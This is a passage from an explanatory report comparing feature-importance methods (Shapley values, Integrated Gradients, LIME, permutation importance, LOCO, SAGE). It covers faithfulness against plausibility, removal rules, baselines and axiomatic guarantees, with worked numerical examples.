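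The tendency is likely to persist even when explanations are faithful, because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction can still look plausible and so mislead. A network may base its prediction on the tumour, as a surgeon would, and still assign the wrong grade. A faithful heat map will then highlight the tumour, because it can show which parts of the image the network used but not why they led to that grade. Requiring faithfulness rules out heat maps that are unrelated to the model, but it doesn't guarantee that a wrong prediction will look wrong.

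In an earlier version of the paper, Jin and colleagues also checked whether metrics that look plausible on one task look plausible on another. They compared the average plausibility of twelve metrics on the brain scans with their plausibility on knee scans, where the networks were only about 70% accurate. The scores were only moderately correlated, and plausibility was significantly lower on the knee scans. They suggest that the harder task and weaker networks may explain this. If so, a metric's plausibility score on one project is a poor reason to choose it for the next.

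### When an explanation should look wrong

Plausible explanations may still be worth having if they lead to better decisions, but they can also lead people to accept more wrong predictions. Jin and colleagues give the example of a model that is 90% accurate, where switching to a more plausible importance metric makes doctors accept its predictions 5 percentage points more often. The doctors then accept 50 more predictions in every 1,000 cases, and five of those will be wrong if an explanation's plausibility is unrelated to whether the prediction is correct.

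The model is right in 45 of the 50 cases, though the paper presents the other five as the harm done by choosing by plausibility. A doctor who is 80% accurate without help would get about 40 right, so accepting the model's answers produces about five more correct decisions. On average, a doctor who is less accurate than the model gets better results by accepting more of its answers.

Jin and colleagues concede this but prove that the benefit has a ceiling. Let h be the doctor's accuracy alone, m the model's accuracy and q the share of predictions the doctor accepts. If the doctor accepts right and wrong predictions equally often, the accuracy of the two together is

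t = q·m + (1 − q)·h

This always lies between h and m. With h at 80% and m at 90%, more plausible explanations can raise t towards 90% but never above it. The hospital could reach 90% by letting the model decide alone, so the doctor and the explanations add no accuracy beyond the model's own.

To do better than both, the doctor must accept right predictions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the doctor accepts 95% of the model's right predictions and 50% of its wrong ones, and is 80% accurate on the cases where the doctor overrules it. The accuracy is then

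0.9 × 0.95 + 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 93.1%

Explanations can help the doctor do this only if they look less convincing when the model is wrong. Making all of them more convincing removes this warning of the model's errors. The simplified calculation assumes that the doctor's errors are unrelated to the model's and that the doctor either adopts the model's answer or ignores it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a real doctor may weigh the model's answer against their own, as a second opinion.

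They also argue that misleading explanations eventually destroy trust in the whole system, because people come to trust something whose behaviour they can predict. They infer this from theories of trust between people and did not measure it. *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a more immediate danger, the "white box paradox", in which persuasive explanations may lead people to rely on wrong advice.

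*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), also by Jacovi and Goldberg, treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem. A person who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right, so a system built to be plausible is designed for a different goal from the user's.

### Whether faithfulness and plausibility conflict

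A faithful explanation can still look right. In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) compared six importance metrics on two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. The models judged the sentiment of film reviews, identified what a user was asking for and sorted newsgroup posts by topic. To score plausibility, Lu and Ma used the language model GPT-4 as the expert who ranked the words in each text. GPT-4's rankings correlated with one human researcher's at 0.71 to 0.86 on samples of 74 to 86 texts from the first two tasks.

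The Shapley value and LIME generally did best on faithfulness, and their top four words overlapped with GPT-4's by more than 60% on the first two tasks. Lu and Ma conclude that developers can aim for both qualities at once.

Much of this overlap could be due to chance. The texts in those two tasks averaged about seven to nine words, so two random four-word lists from the same text would share roughly half their words. Lu and Ma found only a weak correlation between the metrics' full rankings and GPT-4's.

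Their results on the longer newsgroup posts are stronger evidence. They blanked out the words that each metric ranked highest and measured how far the model's score fell, a faithfulness test known as comprehensiveness. They did the same with the words that GPT-4 had chosen from the text and the topic, without access to the model's workings. On BERT, GPT-4's words scored 0.58, compared with 0.89 for the Shapley value, 0.69 for LIME and 0.22 for Integrated Gradients. GPT-4's words scored higher than those of four of the six metrics on BERT and five of the six on RoBERTa.

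So these models apparently relied largely on words that a knowledgeable reader would pick. That puts them in the top row of Wang and Wang's table, where faithful attributions look plausible anyway. The study is good evidence that attributions can be both faithful and plausible. But it does not test selection by plausibility on a model that relies on a shortcut, which is the case where the argument against such selection applies.

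### What plausibility is good for

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, still lists plausibility as a desirable property because explanations that match people's expectations are easier to accept and interpret. Acceptance is a doubtful benefit if people also accept wrong predictions, as the surgeons' ratings suggest they might. Ease of interpretation is a better reason, since a faithful heat map is of little use to someone who cannot tell what it highlights.

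Jin and colleagues agree that plausible features help people understand an explanation, but they think there are other ways to do this. They imagine a classifier that tells bees from flies. If the explanation highlights an odd patch of the insect, a viewer may not know which feature the patch represents. Highlighting a part that people use to tell the insects apart would solve this, but so would keeping the patch and adding a few words to say what it shows. With the second solution, the explanation still reflects the model. They offer this as an illustration and did not test it on users.

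*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) favours plausibility even more strongly. It reports that users never expressed a wish to understand how an algorithm works, and argues that explanations should make sense in the user's context rather than strictly match the algorithm. One expert quoted in the paper warns that in critical medical uses a false explanation could be more fatal. The paper's argument is persuasive when the aim is to teach, because a clear account of how doctors recognise a lesion is useful whatever the classifier does. But a doctor deciding whether to accept a particular prediction needs to know whether the classifier found the lesion, even if the doctor has no interest in gradients or Shapley values.

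Plausibility is most useful for judging the model, once there is good evidence that the importance metric is faithful. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) requires faithfulness before asking users to judge plausibility, to help them check the model's decisions and notice possible errors. Jin and colleagues also allow plausibility as an intermediate measurement, for example to test whether a metric's explanations are less plausible when the model is wrong, or whether they reveal a bias.

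Without evidence of faithfulness, a strange explanation is hard to interpret because, as the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) notes, it may come from a fault in the model or a fault in the explanation method. The evidence to settle which has to come from outside the picture, as it did for the classifier that relied on words from message headers. For the scan classifier, the analyst could paint over the hospital's mark and run the model again. If its score for a lesion drops sharply, metric A was right and the classifier needs retraining. If the score barely changes, the analyst should look for a fault in metric A.

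## Deciding what the score has to measure

People ask different questions about the same model. A doctor may want to know why a classifier flagged one scan. The classifier's developer may want to know which inputs its accuracy depends on, and a medical researcher may want to know which signs on a scan are associated with disease. No importance metric suits all three questions, so deciding which one to ask rules out many metrics before anyone runs a test.

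Importance metrics can give very different scores even for a model with two features. Suppose x1 and x2 are a patient's blood pressure in the left and right arm. Each has a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.9. The model is f = x1, so it uses only the left-arm reading.

### One prediction or many, output or error

If both of a patient's readings are 0, the model's output is average. An attribution that compares this patient with the average patient therefore gives both features zero. For a patient with two readings of 1, it gives x1 a score of 1. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, state the general formula for a linear model, where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and μᵢ its average:

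aᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

This is the Shapley value when absent features take values drawn independently of the other features. A local score of zero may mean only that the feature has an ordinary value for this patient. An analyst needs a global score to find out whether the model uses the feature at all.

The simplest global score is the average absolute value of the local scores. It describes the model's output, regardless of whether that output is correct. Other global metrics measure how much the model's error grows when a feature is missing. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) covers these error-based metrics.

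The two kinds of score can contradict each other. If f is still x1 but the outcome y is a standard normal variable unrelated to either reading, the output depends entirely on x1, whose local scores have an average size of about 0.8. But x1 doesn't help predict y. The mean squared error is 2, and it stays at 2 if someone shuffles x1 among the patients. Predicting the average outcome for everyone would cut the error to 1, so using x1 makes the predictions worse. An auditor who wants to know what drives decisions needs the score based on output, and a hospital deciding which measurements to keep paying for needs the one based on error.

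Error-based metrics require the true outcomes, preferably for cases the model was not trained on. Ewald and colleagues cite earlier work in which random noise looked important because the analysts computed the scores on training data.

### The baseline

Output-based scores also need a reference input to compare against. According to Sarpong and Commey, common choices are all zeros, the average input, random draws from the training data, and a reference suited to the type of data, such as a blurred copy of the image.

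Zero is a convenient baseline but can be a strange one. An age of zero means a newborn, and no living person has a blood pressure of zero. Under Integrated Gradients, or Shapley values with a single baseline, a feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero because replacing it changes nothing. If the baseline is a black image, a crow's black pixels get no importance even if the model uses them to recognise the bird.

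Averaging over many reference inputs avoids relying on one arbitrary point, but it changes what the scores mean. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) discusses the model f = x1 + x2, in which each feature is either 1 or 2. Suppose x1 is 2 in 90% of cases and x2 is 2 in half of them. For the input (2, 2), the Shapley values are (1, 1) against the baseline (1, 1), but (0.1, 0.5) against the average over the data. Sundararajan and Najmi had earlier considered such unequal scores a flaw, because the two features have the same role in the model. Janzing and colleagues reply that a value further from its average does more to make the output unusual.

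Their reply is convincing for a reader who wants to know why this output differs from the average, but it doesn't help one who has a different comparison in mind. The baseline should be the alternative the reader cares about, such as a healthy patient for a diagnosis or an approved applicant for a refused loan.

### Why an unused feature can get credit

When the baseline is a distribution, the analyst must also decide which values can replace the absent features. Interventional removal draws them from all patients, while conditional removal draws them from patients who resemble this one in the remaining features. For the blood-pressure model and a patient with readings (1, 1), the expected outputs are as follows.

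| Features present | Interventional removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. The average left-arm reading is 0 among all patients, but 0.9 among patients whose right-arm reading is 1, because the correlation is 0.9.

Under interventional removal, x1 adds 1 whether it comes first or second and x2 adds nothing, so the Shapley values are (1, 0). Under conditional removal, x2 adds 0.9 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, for an average of 0.45. Feature x1 adds 1 when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, for an average of 0.55.

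The conditional attribution is therefore (0.55, 0.45), although the model never uses x2. For any correlation ρ, it is (1 − ρ/2, ρ/2), so an unused feature that exactly copies a used one gets half the credit. Sarpong and Commey note that the two removal rules give the same attributions only if the features are independent.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues consider conditional removal a mistake. They distinguish a patient's actual characteristics from the program's inputs. The two blood pressures may have a common cause in the body, but the only causal relation that matters inside the program is that the inputs determine the output. Someone can set the left-arm input to 1 without changing the right-arm input, which keeps its usual distribution. Averaging over that distribution is interventional removal, and it requires no knowledge of how the body works.

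Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal but, because that is hard to compute, approximated it by treating the features as independent. In effect, their software used interventional removal. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right and the definition wrong, and they wanted their argument to stop other researchers from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional version.

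Chen and colleagues recommend interventional removal for explanations meant to be "true to the model" and conditional removal for those meant to be "true to the data", and they illustrate each with an experiment.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model the interventional score is exactly the change that resetting the feature produces. The experiment therefore illustrates the definition more than it tests it. It also changes one number at a time, whereas an applicant who pays off a debt may change several at once.

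For the second, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated each patient's response to a drug by adding up the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes, plus some noise, so they knew which genes mattered. Then they fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that keeps few features and tends to pick one from each correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than ranking by interventional ones, because a gene that the Lasso had dropped could still get credit through a correlated gene that it had kept.

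This is useful for drawing up a list of genes to test in the laboratory, but it does not separate the true genes from those correlated with them, since both get credit. Chen and colleagues also found that Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features, recovered more true genes than the Lasso even with interventional values. Fitting it took seconds, whereas calculating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. When the aim is to learn about the data, changing the model can work as well as changing the removal rule.

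Giving credit to features the model doesn't use could also help an auditor look for hidden reliance on a protected characteristic. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on the health records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They left body mass index out of the model but included it in the explanation, where it received importance under conditional removal and none under interventional removal. They acknowledge that an auditor could instead check which features correlate with the protected characteristic.

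*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, in which the analyst imagines changing the feature in the real world and accounts for what else would change as a result. The attribution then depends on why the features are correlated. If the pressure readings in both arms depend on the heart, raising one would not raise the other, so the attribution is (1, 0). If x2 were instead a patient's salt intake, and salt caused the whole correlation with blood pressure, setting x2 to 1 would raise the expected x1 to 0.9 and the attribution would be (0.55, 0.45). The analyst must therefore know the causal structure to use this method.

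Janzing and colleagues have the better case when the question is what a model does with its inputs. A reader who sees 0.45 beside the right-arm reading will assume that the model uses it. The number does have a meaning, because a nurse who knew only the right-arm reading could predict much of the model's output, but that depends on the patients as well as the model. The best argument against interventional removal is that it runs the model on inputs that could never occur. Permutation importance has the same problem.

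### Permutation, refitting and SAGE

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. It measures how much a trained model's accuracy depends on a feature. The analyst shuffles that feature's values among the cases, leaves everything else in place, and runs the same model again:

importance of i = error with feature i shuffled − original error

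Suppose the outcome in the blood-pressure example is y = x1, so the model predicts perfectly. After shuffling x1, each patient has the left-arm reading of a random other patient. The squared difference between two independent standard normal readings averages 1 + 1 = 2, so the error rises from 0 to 2. Shuffling x2 leaves the error at 0.

LOCO (leave one covariate out, where "covariate" is a statistician's word for a feature) removes the feature from the data and trains a new model without it:

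importance of i = error of the model refitted without i − original error

Without x1, the best prediction of y is 0.9·x2, and its mean squared error is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. So x1 scores 2.0 by permutation and 0.19 by LOCO. The trained model would fail badly if the left-arm readings were scrambled, but a hospital that stopped taking them could train a replacement model and lose little accuracy.

LOCO is therefore suited to deciding whether a measurement is worth collecting, but it can mislead anyone asking what the current model uses. If x2 were an exact copy of x1, LOCO would give both features a score of zero, although the model depends completely on x1. Removing both together would reveal their importance. Ewald and colleagues describe versions of LOCO for groups of features, but each group requires another training run.

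SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) divides the model's accuracy among its features. It measures how much each set of features reduces the error compared with always predicting the average, then takes Shapley values of those reductions. Here, always predicting the average gives an error of 1 and the full model gives 0, so the features share a reduction of 1. Under conditional removal, x2 reduces the error by 0.81 when it is added first and by nothing when it is added after x1. It therefore gets the average of the two, 0.405, and x1 gets the other 0.595.

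| Metric | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2.0 | 0 |
| LOCO | 0.19 | 0 |
| SAGE, interventional | 1 | 0 |
| SAGE, conditional | 0.595 | 0.405 |

SAGE suits an analyst who wants feature scores that add up to the model's total improvement over guessing the average. With conditional removal, a feature's score may reflect information that another feature already supplies. The analyst must also estimate how the features depend on one another, which is difficult when there are many features. With interventional removal, SAGE can give negative scores that are hard to interpret, and Ewald and colleagues say they can't give clear guidance on what that version reveals about the data.

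### Impurity importance in tree models

Tree models have their own metric, called impurity importance. A decision tree is built by repeatedly splitting the training cases into two groups, for example at an income of $40,000, to make the outcomes within each group more similar. Impurity measures how mixed a group's outcomes are. Impurity importance adds up the reduction in impurity from every split on a feature, and a forest averages these totals over its trees. The score takes almost no extra computation because training already calculates the reductions.

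Split-based importance measures how much a feature helped the trees fit their training data. This favors features that offer more places to split. A yes/no answer allows one split, whereas a random patient number with 1,000 different values allows 999. With so many possible splits, some split on the patient number will separate the training outcomes by luck, and the number will receive a higher importance score even though it is useless. Hooker and Mentch (2019) note this bias in passing in *Please Stop Permuting Features* and mention that corrections exist. Permutation importance on new cases would show that the patient number is useless, since shuffling it would not make the predictions worse on average.

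### Inputs that cannot occur

Shuffling creates combinations that do not exist. In Hooker and Mentch's example, shuffling pregnancy status in data that also contain gender means the model makes predictions for pregnant men. In the blood-pressure data, shuffling can pair a left-arm reading of 2 with a right-arm reading of −2. The gap between a patient's two readings has a standard deviation of about 0.45 on this scale, so a gap of 4 is about nine standard deviations.

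This is harmless for f = x1, which ignores the right arm. A flexible model may behave oddly on such inputs because it had no training data there. Hooker and Mentch tested this on simulated data with ten features whose effects they knew. Five features had a coefficient of 1, and the others ranged from 0 to 1.5. They trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases and repeated the simulation 50 times.

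With independent features, all three kinds of model gave the correct ranking. The researchers then gave two of the five equal features a correlation of 0.9. Permutation importance for the forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear models still gave the correct ranking, so the error requires both correlated features and a flexible model.

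The result for forests arises because each tree predicts by averaging the training outcomes inside a box-shaped region. Suppose the outcome depends only on x1, and shuffling creates a case with a high x1 and a low x2. No training cases are nearby, so the box must extend until it reaches some. In some trees it reaches cases where both features are high, but in others it reaches cases where both are low, which have low outcomes. These low outcomes pull down the forest's prediction, so x2 appears to matter. Neural networks have a different weakness. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on the same kind of data and found that their predictions varied much more away from the training data.

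Every remedy takes extra work. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) write in the subtitle of *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* that variable importance "requires at least one more model". The extra model can be a new predictor, as in LOCO, or a model of how the feature depends on the others.

Conditional permutation uses the second kind. A patient's left-arm reading equals 0.9·x2 plus a remainder with a variance of 0.19. The analyst shuffles only the remainders, so each new left-arm reading is still consistent with the patient's right-arm reading. The error rises by 2 × 0.19 = 0.38, compared with 2.0 for ordinary permutation. In Hooker and Mentch's simulations, conditional permutation and several kinds of refitting ranked the features in the same order, apart from random variation. These methods also reduced the importance of correlated features, as LOCO does.

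Shuffling remainders can still produce impossible values if the features don't follow a normal distribution. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first converts each feature to a normal scale using the ranks of its values, then shuffles the remainders on that scale and converts the result back. They prove that the new cases follow the original distribution if the converted features are jointly normal, which may not be true of real data. They also argue that SHAP, as people usually compute it, has the same problem with impossible inputs.

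Whether ordinary permutation gives a wrong answer in these cases depends on the question. Ewald and colleagues describe a model f = x1 − x2 in which the two features are always equal, so its output is always 0. If the outcome is a standard normal variable unrelated to both features, the error is 1. Shuffling x1 raises the error to 3, so x1 gets an importance of 2 even though it is unrelated to the outcome. A linear regression they fitted to simulated data learned almost this pattern by chance, with the terms 0.36·x1 − 0.36·x2.

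The score of 2 is false as evidence about the outcome, but it is correct as a warning about the model, whose predictions would go wrong if the cuff on one arm broke. An engineer who worries about faulty sensors should check how the model behaves on inputs that don't normally occur, while a scientist who wants to know what predicts the outcome should keep to realistic inputs.

### What a score can reveal about the world

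Ewald and colleagues wrote their guide for scientists who use a model to learn about the data behind it. They distinguish between a feature that is informative about an outcome by itself and one that adds information to what the other features provide. The right-arm reading is informative by itself but adds nothing once the left-arm reading is known. A feature can also add information without being informative by itself. If the outcome is 1 exactly when two coin tosses differ, neither toss helps predict it by itself, but the second determines it once the first is known.

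No single score can show both relations. To find out whether a feature is informative by itself, the guide suggests fitting a model to that feature alone or using a statistical test of association. To measure the information a feature adds to the others, it recommends LOCO or conditional permutation. Ordinary permutation importance can't show that a feature is informative without an independence assumption that real data rarely satisfy.

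The guide compares the two metrics on 731 days of bicycle rentals, using a random forest that explained 90% of the variation in the test data. Permutation importance ranked the year and the month among the top six features, whereas LOCO had wind speed and weather conditions in their place. A forest refitted without the year would lose little accuracy because another feature, the number of days since the start of 2011, already determines the year, but no feature can replace wind speed in this way.

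Even a correct conclusion about association can hide how much a feature matters. In a simulation from the guide, the outcome is x4 + x5 + x4·x5 plus noise, and x4 is a slightly noisy copy of x3. Ewald and colleagues say that only x5 adds information beyond the other features, and that LOCO correctly picks it out. By their formula, x4 also adds a little, since x3 does not match it exactly. When the noise in x4 has a standard deviation of 0.1, LOCO should give x4 about 1% of the importance of x5, although the two have equal roles in the formula for the outcome.

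Most of the guide's results also assume a model that predicts as well as any model could, which nobody can confirm in practice. Equally accurate models may rely on different features. For example, if x1 and x2 were exact copies, a model could use either one or their average. Ewald and colleagues describe methods that report the range of a feature's importance over many accurate models. That range is better evidence about the world than one model's score.

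Many researchers skip these precautions. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), Ragodos, Wang and colleagues examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42% of the papers used the scores to draw conclusions about the data, and that another 15% used ambiguous language. Some researchers took a positive score to mean that a feature increases the outcome, and others ranked real influences by the size of the scores. One paper claimed to show what drives hotel guests' satisfaction.

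Leading journals supplied 109 of the 150 papers (73%) and 76% of those that clearly made this mistake, so the mistake was about as common there as elsewhere. Ragodos and colleagues collected papers until they had 150 and classified the wording themselves, so the 42% is not a precise estimate for the whole field.

To show the danger, they simulated 5,000 loan applications with a known approval rule and trained a neural network that was 86% accurate. The rule gives credit score the largest coefficient and slightly favors married applicants. For one approved applicant, called John, SHAP gave the largest importance score to his record of late payments and a negative score to his being married.

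These two discrepancies have different causes. John had no late payments, while the average applicant had about twelve, so even an exact attribution would give him substantial credit. SHAP measures the effect of a value's distance from the average, but the researchers compared it with the effect of a one-unit change. Ragodos and colleagues recognise this and find that dividing each score by that distance brings it closer to the true effect. The negative score for marriage is harder to justify, because John is married and the rule rewards marriage. Either the network had learned the wrong effect or the software had estimated the score badly.

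The test used 100 simulated applicants. Neither SHAP nor LIME reliably recovered the signs of the true effects, their order or the most important features, and SHAP did worse than LIME. Averaging explanations over several accurate models was one remedy that helped, but none removed the problem. The researchers recommend using such scores to suggest hypotheses and then testing them by other means.

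Even a true association does not show what happens if someone changes the feature. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally relevant if setting it to different values changes the distribution of the outcome. A symptom can predict a disease perfectly and fail this test, because treating the symptom does not change the disease. The metrics in this table therefore cover every question except the last.

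| Question | Suitable metric | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Why does this prediction differ from a chosen comparison? | Shapley values with interventional removal, or Integrated Gradients with one baseline | The baseline may be unsuitable, and the calculation may use unrealistic inputs |
| What does knowing a feature suggest about this prediction? | Shapley values with conditional removal | Unused features can get credit |
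| Which features move the model's output across a dataset? | Average size of interventional Shapley values | It ignores whether the predictions are right |
| Which features does this model's accuracy depend on? | Permutation importance on new cases | Flexible models can behave oddly when shuffling breaks correlations |
| How much does each feature contribute to total accuracy? | SAGE | The shares depend on the removal rule |
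| Does a feature add information to the others? | LOCO or conditional permutation | Near-copies can all score close to zero |
| Is a feature informative by itself? | A model fitted to that feature alone, or a test of association | It misses features that matter only in combination |
| What helped a tree model fit its training data? | Impurity importance | It favours features with many possible splits |
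| What would happen if someone changed the feature in the world? | An experiment or a causal analysis | Importance scores alone cannot settle it |

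## What mathematical guarantees can settle

Some importance metrics can be ruled out without testing because their formulas lack a property that the question requires. Researchers state such properties as axioms, conditions that a metric must meet for every model and every input. A proof can show that a metric meets an axiom, and a single counterexample is enough to show that it does not.

### The main axioms

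In the table, f is the model, x the input, b the baseline and aᵢ the score of feature i.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The scores add up to the change from the baseline | Σ aᵢ = f(x) − f(b) |
| Dummy | A feature that the model never uses scores zero | If f does not depend on xᵢ, then aᵢ = 0 |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values get equal scores | If swapping i and j never changes f, and xᵢ = xⱼ and bᵢ = bⱼ, then aᵢ = aⱼ |
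| Linearity | Scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores | a(c·f + d·g) = c·a(f) + d·a(g) |
| Sensitivity | If changing one feature accounts for the whole change in output, its score is not zero | If x and b differ only in feature i and f(x) ≠ f(b), then aᵢ ≠ 0 |
| Implementation invariance | Two models that compute the same function get the same scores | If f = g for every input, then a(f) = a(g) |

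With a single fixed baseline and a model whose slope can be integrated, the five metrics from the start of the report compare as follows.

| | Gradient | Occlusion | Integrated Gradients | Shapley value | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dummy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Linearity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
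| Sensitivity | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

LIME fits its scores to randomly altered copies of the input, so an unused feature can get a small score by chance. Its penalty on complicated explanations breaks linearity and can push a small but real effect to zero. The gradient fails sensitivity on 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the function from the start of the report, because it gives the only feature a score of zero where the function is flat. This function is a counterexample to Sarpong and Commey's claim that the raw gradient meets the sensitivity axiom without being complete.

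All five metrics pass the last axiom because they use only the model's outputs or slopes. DeepLIFT, which passes the change in output back through a neural network layer by layer, does not. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two networks:

ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still get different scores from DeepLIFT. For one such pair, at the input (3, 1) with a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT's scores are (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT's scores therefore depend partly on how an engineer wrote the model.

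### What "the only method" means

Advocates of the Shapley value often point out that it is the only method that satisfies certain axioms. Lloyd Shapley proved this in 1953 for a fixed value function v, where v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. His dummy and symmetry axioms also refer to v, not the model f. A feature is a dummy if adding it never changes v, and two features are symmetric if adding one always has the same effect on v as adding the other.

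The model f = 3·x1 + 4·x2·x3, at the input (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, illustrates the argument. Here v(S) is 3 if S contains x1, plus 4 if S contains both x2 and x3. By linearity, we can score the two parts separately. In the first part, x2 and x3 are dummies, so by completeness x1 gets all 3 points. In the second part, x1 is a dummy and x2 and x3 are symmetric, so they get 2 each. The result is (3, 2, 2), and no other list satisfies all four axioms. The proof works in general because any value function splits into parts of this kind.

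The theorem does not help choose the value function v. In the blood-pressure example, the Shapley values were (1, 0) under interventional removal and (0.55, 0.45) under conditional removal, and each pair is the unique solution for its own value function. The second pair gives credit to the right-arm reading, which the model ignores. It still satisfies Shapley's dummy axiom, because knowing that reading changes the expected output and so changes v. *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2020) explains that this happens because such scores depend on the data distribution as well as the model.

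The baseline matters in the same way. Sarpong and Commey use the model f = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives (½, ½) against a baseline of (0, 0), but (0, 1) against a baseline of (1, 0), because only x2 differs from the second baseline.

Integrated Gradients has uniqueness theorems of its own. Sundararajan and colleagues offered the first, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn added three more in 2025. According to Sarpong and Commey, each theorem fixes the class of methods and the path from baseline to input in advance.

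The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients can each be the only method that satisfies its own axioms and still disagree, as they did on 4·x2²·x3, because their symmetry axioms differ. Removing either feature eliminates the whole output, so the two features are symmetric in v and get equal Shapley values. Only one is squared, so they are not interchangeable in f. The symmetry axiom for Integrated Gradients therefore doesn't apply, and the method can give them different scores. Someone who cares only about whether features are present or absent has a reason to prefer the Shapley value here, but that reason comes from the question they are asking.

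### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, compare methods by what they approximate. They prove that eight popular methods all fit a linear model g to f around the input x, by minimising an average loss:

g* = argmin over g of E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)]

Here ξ is a random change to the input. The methods differ in how they draw ξ, and in whether the loss ℓ compares the outputs of f and g or their slopes.

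| Method | Inputs around x | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x plus vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | x plus noise of a chosen width | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features | x plus noise of a chosen width | Outputs |
| Gradient × input | x multiplied by a number just below 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients, with a zero baseline | x multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
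| Occlusion | On/off patterns that single out one feature | Outputs |
| LIME | Random on/off patterns, with more weight near x | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Random on/off patterns, with Shapley's weights | Outputs |

For f(x) = x² at x = 1, the gradient is 2. Extrapolating with that slope gives 1.2 at x = 1.1, close to the true 1.21, but −1 at x = 0, where the true output is 0. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline uses the average slope between 0 and 1, which is 1. That slope gives the correct output at x = 0 but a less accurate 1.1 at x = 1.1.

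Han and colleagues turn this into a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case loss that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst loss is at least d. This is because every linear explanation has a loss of at least d at some input, so its worst loss is at least d in any neighbourhood containing that input. If f is itself linear, d is zero and the bound is trivial. Even when d is large, the neighbourhood with the high loss may be one that nobody cares about.

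It helps to choose the neighbourhood, the set of relevant inputs, before choosing a metric. If a doctor asks how the result would change with a slightly higher blood pressure, the relevant inputs are x plus a little noise, which points to the gradient or SmoothGrad. If the doctor asks how much the reading contributed to the result compared with a healthy one, the relevant inputs either keep the reading or replace it with the healthy value.

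Han and colleagues also recommend methods that return the model's coefficients when the model is linear. On continuous data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do this, while the other five methods return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. This criterion makes sense only if the reader wants the coefficients. For the investor at the start of the report, the products were useful and the coefficients were misleading.

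They have a better argument against on/off patterns for continuous features. The function sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so occlusion gives the feature no importance at x = 1, although the output is falling steeply there.

They also tested the theorem on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. For 100 test cases, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should barely affect the output if the ranking is good. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did best. When they instead added random noise, using the same network and explanations, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

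### What complete scores cannot reveal about nearby inputs

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that using a feature's Shapley value to predict what would happen if the feature changed can be no better than guessing. People often use Shapley values this way. In a study of cancer trials, for example, researchers took values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results.

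The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete in this sense if its scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline distribution. Linearity is narrower here than in the axiom above. It requires only that when the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with interventional removal meet both conditions. The theorem does not apply to the gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, because they are not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional removal but have not proved it.

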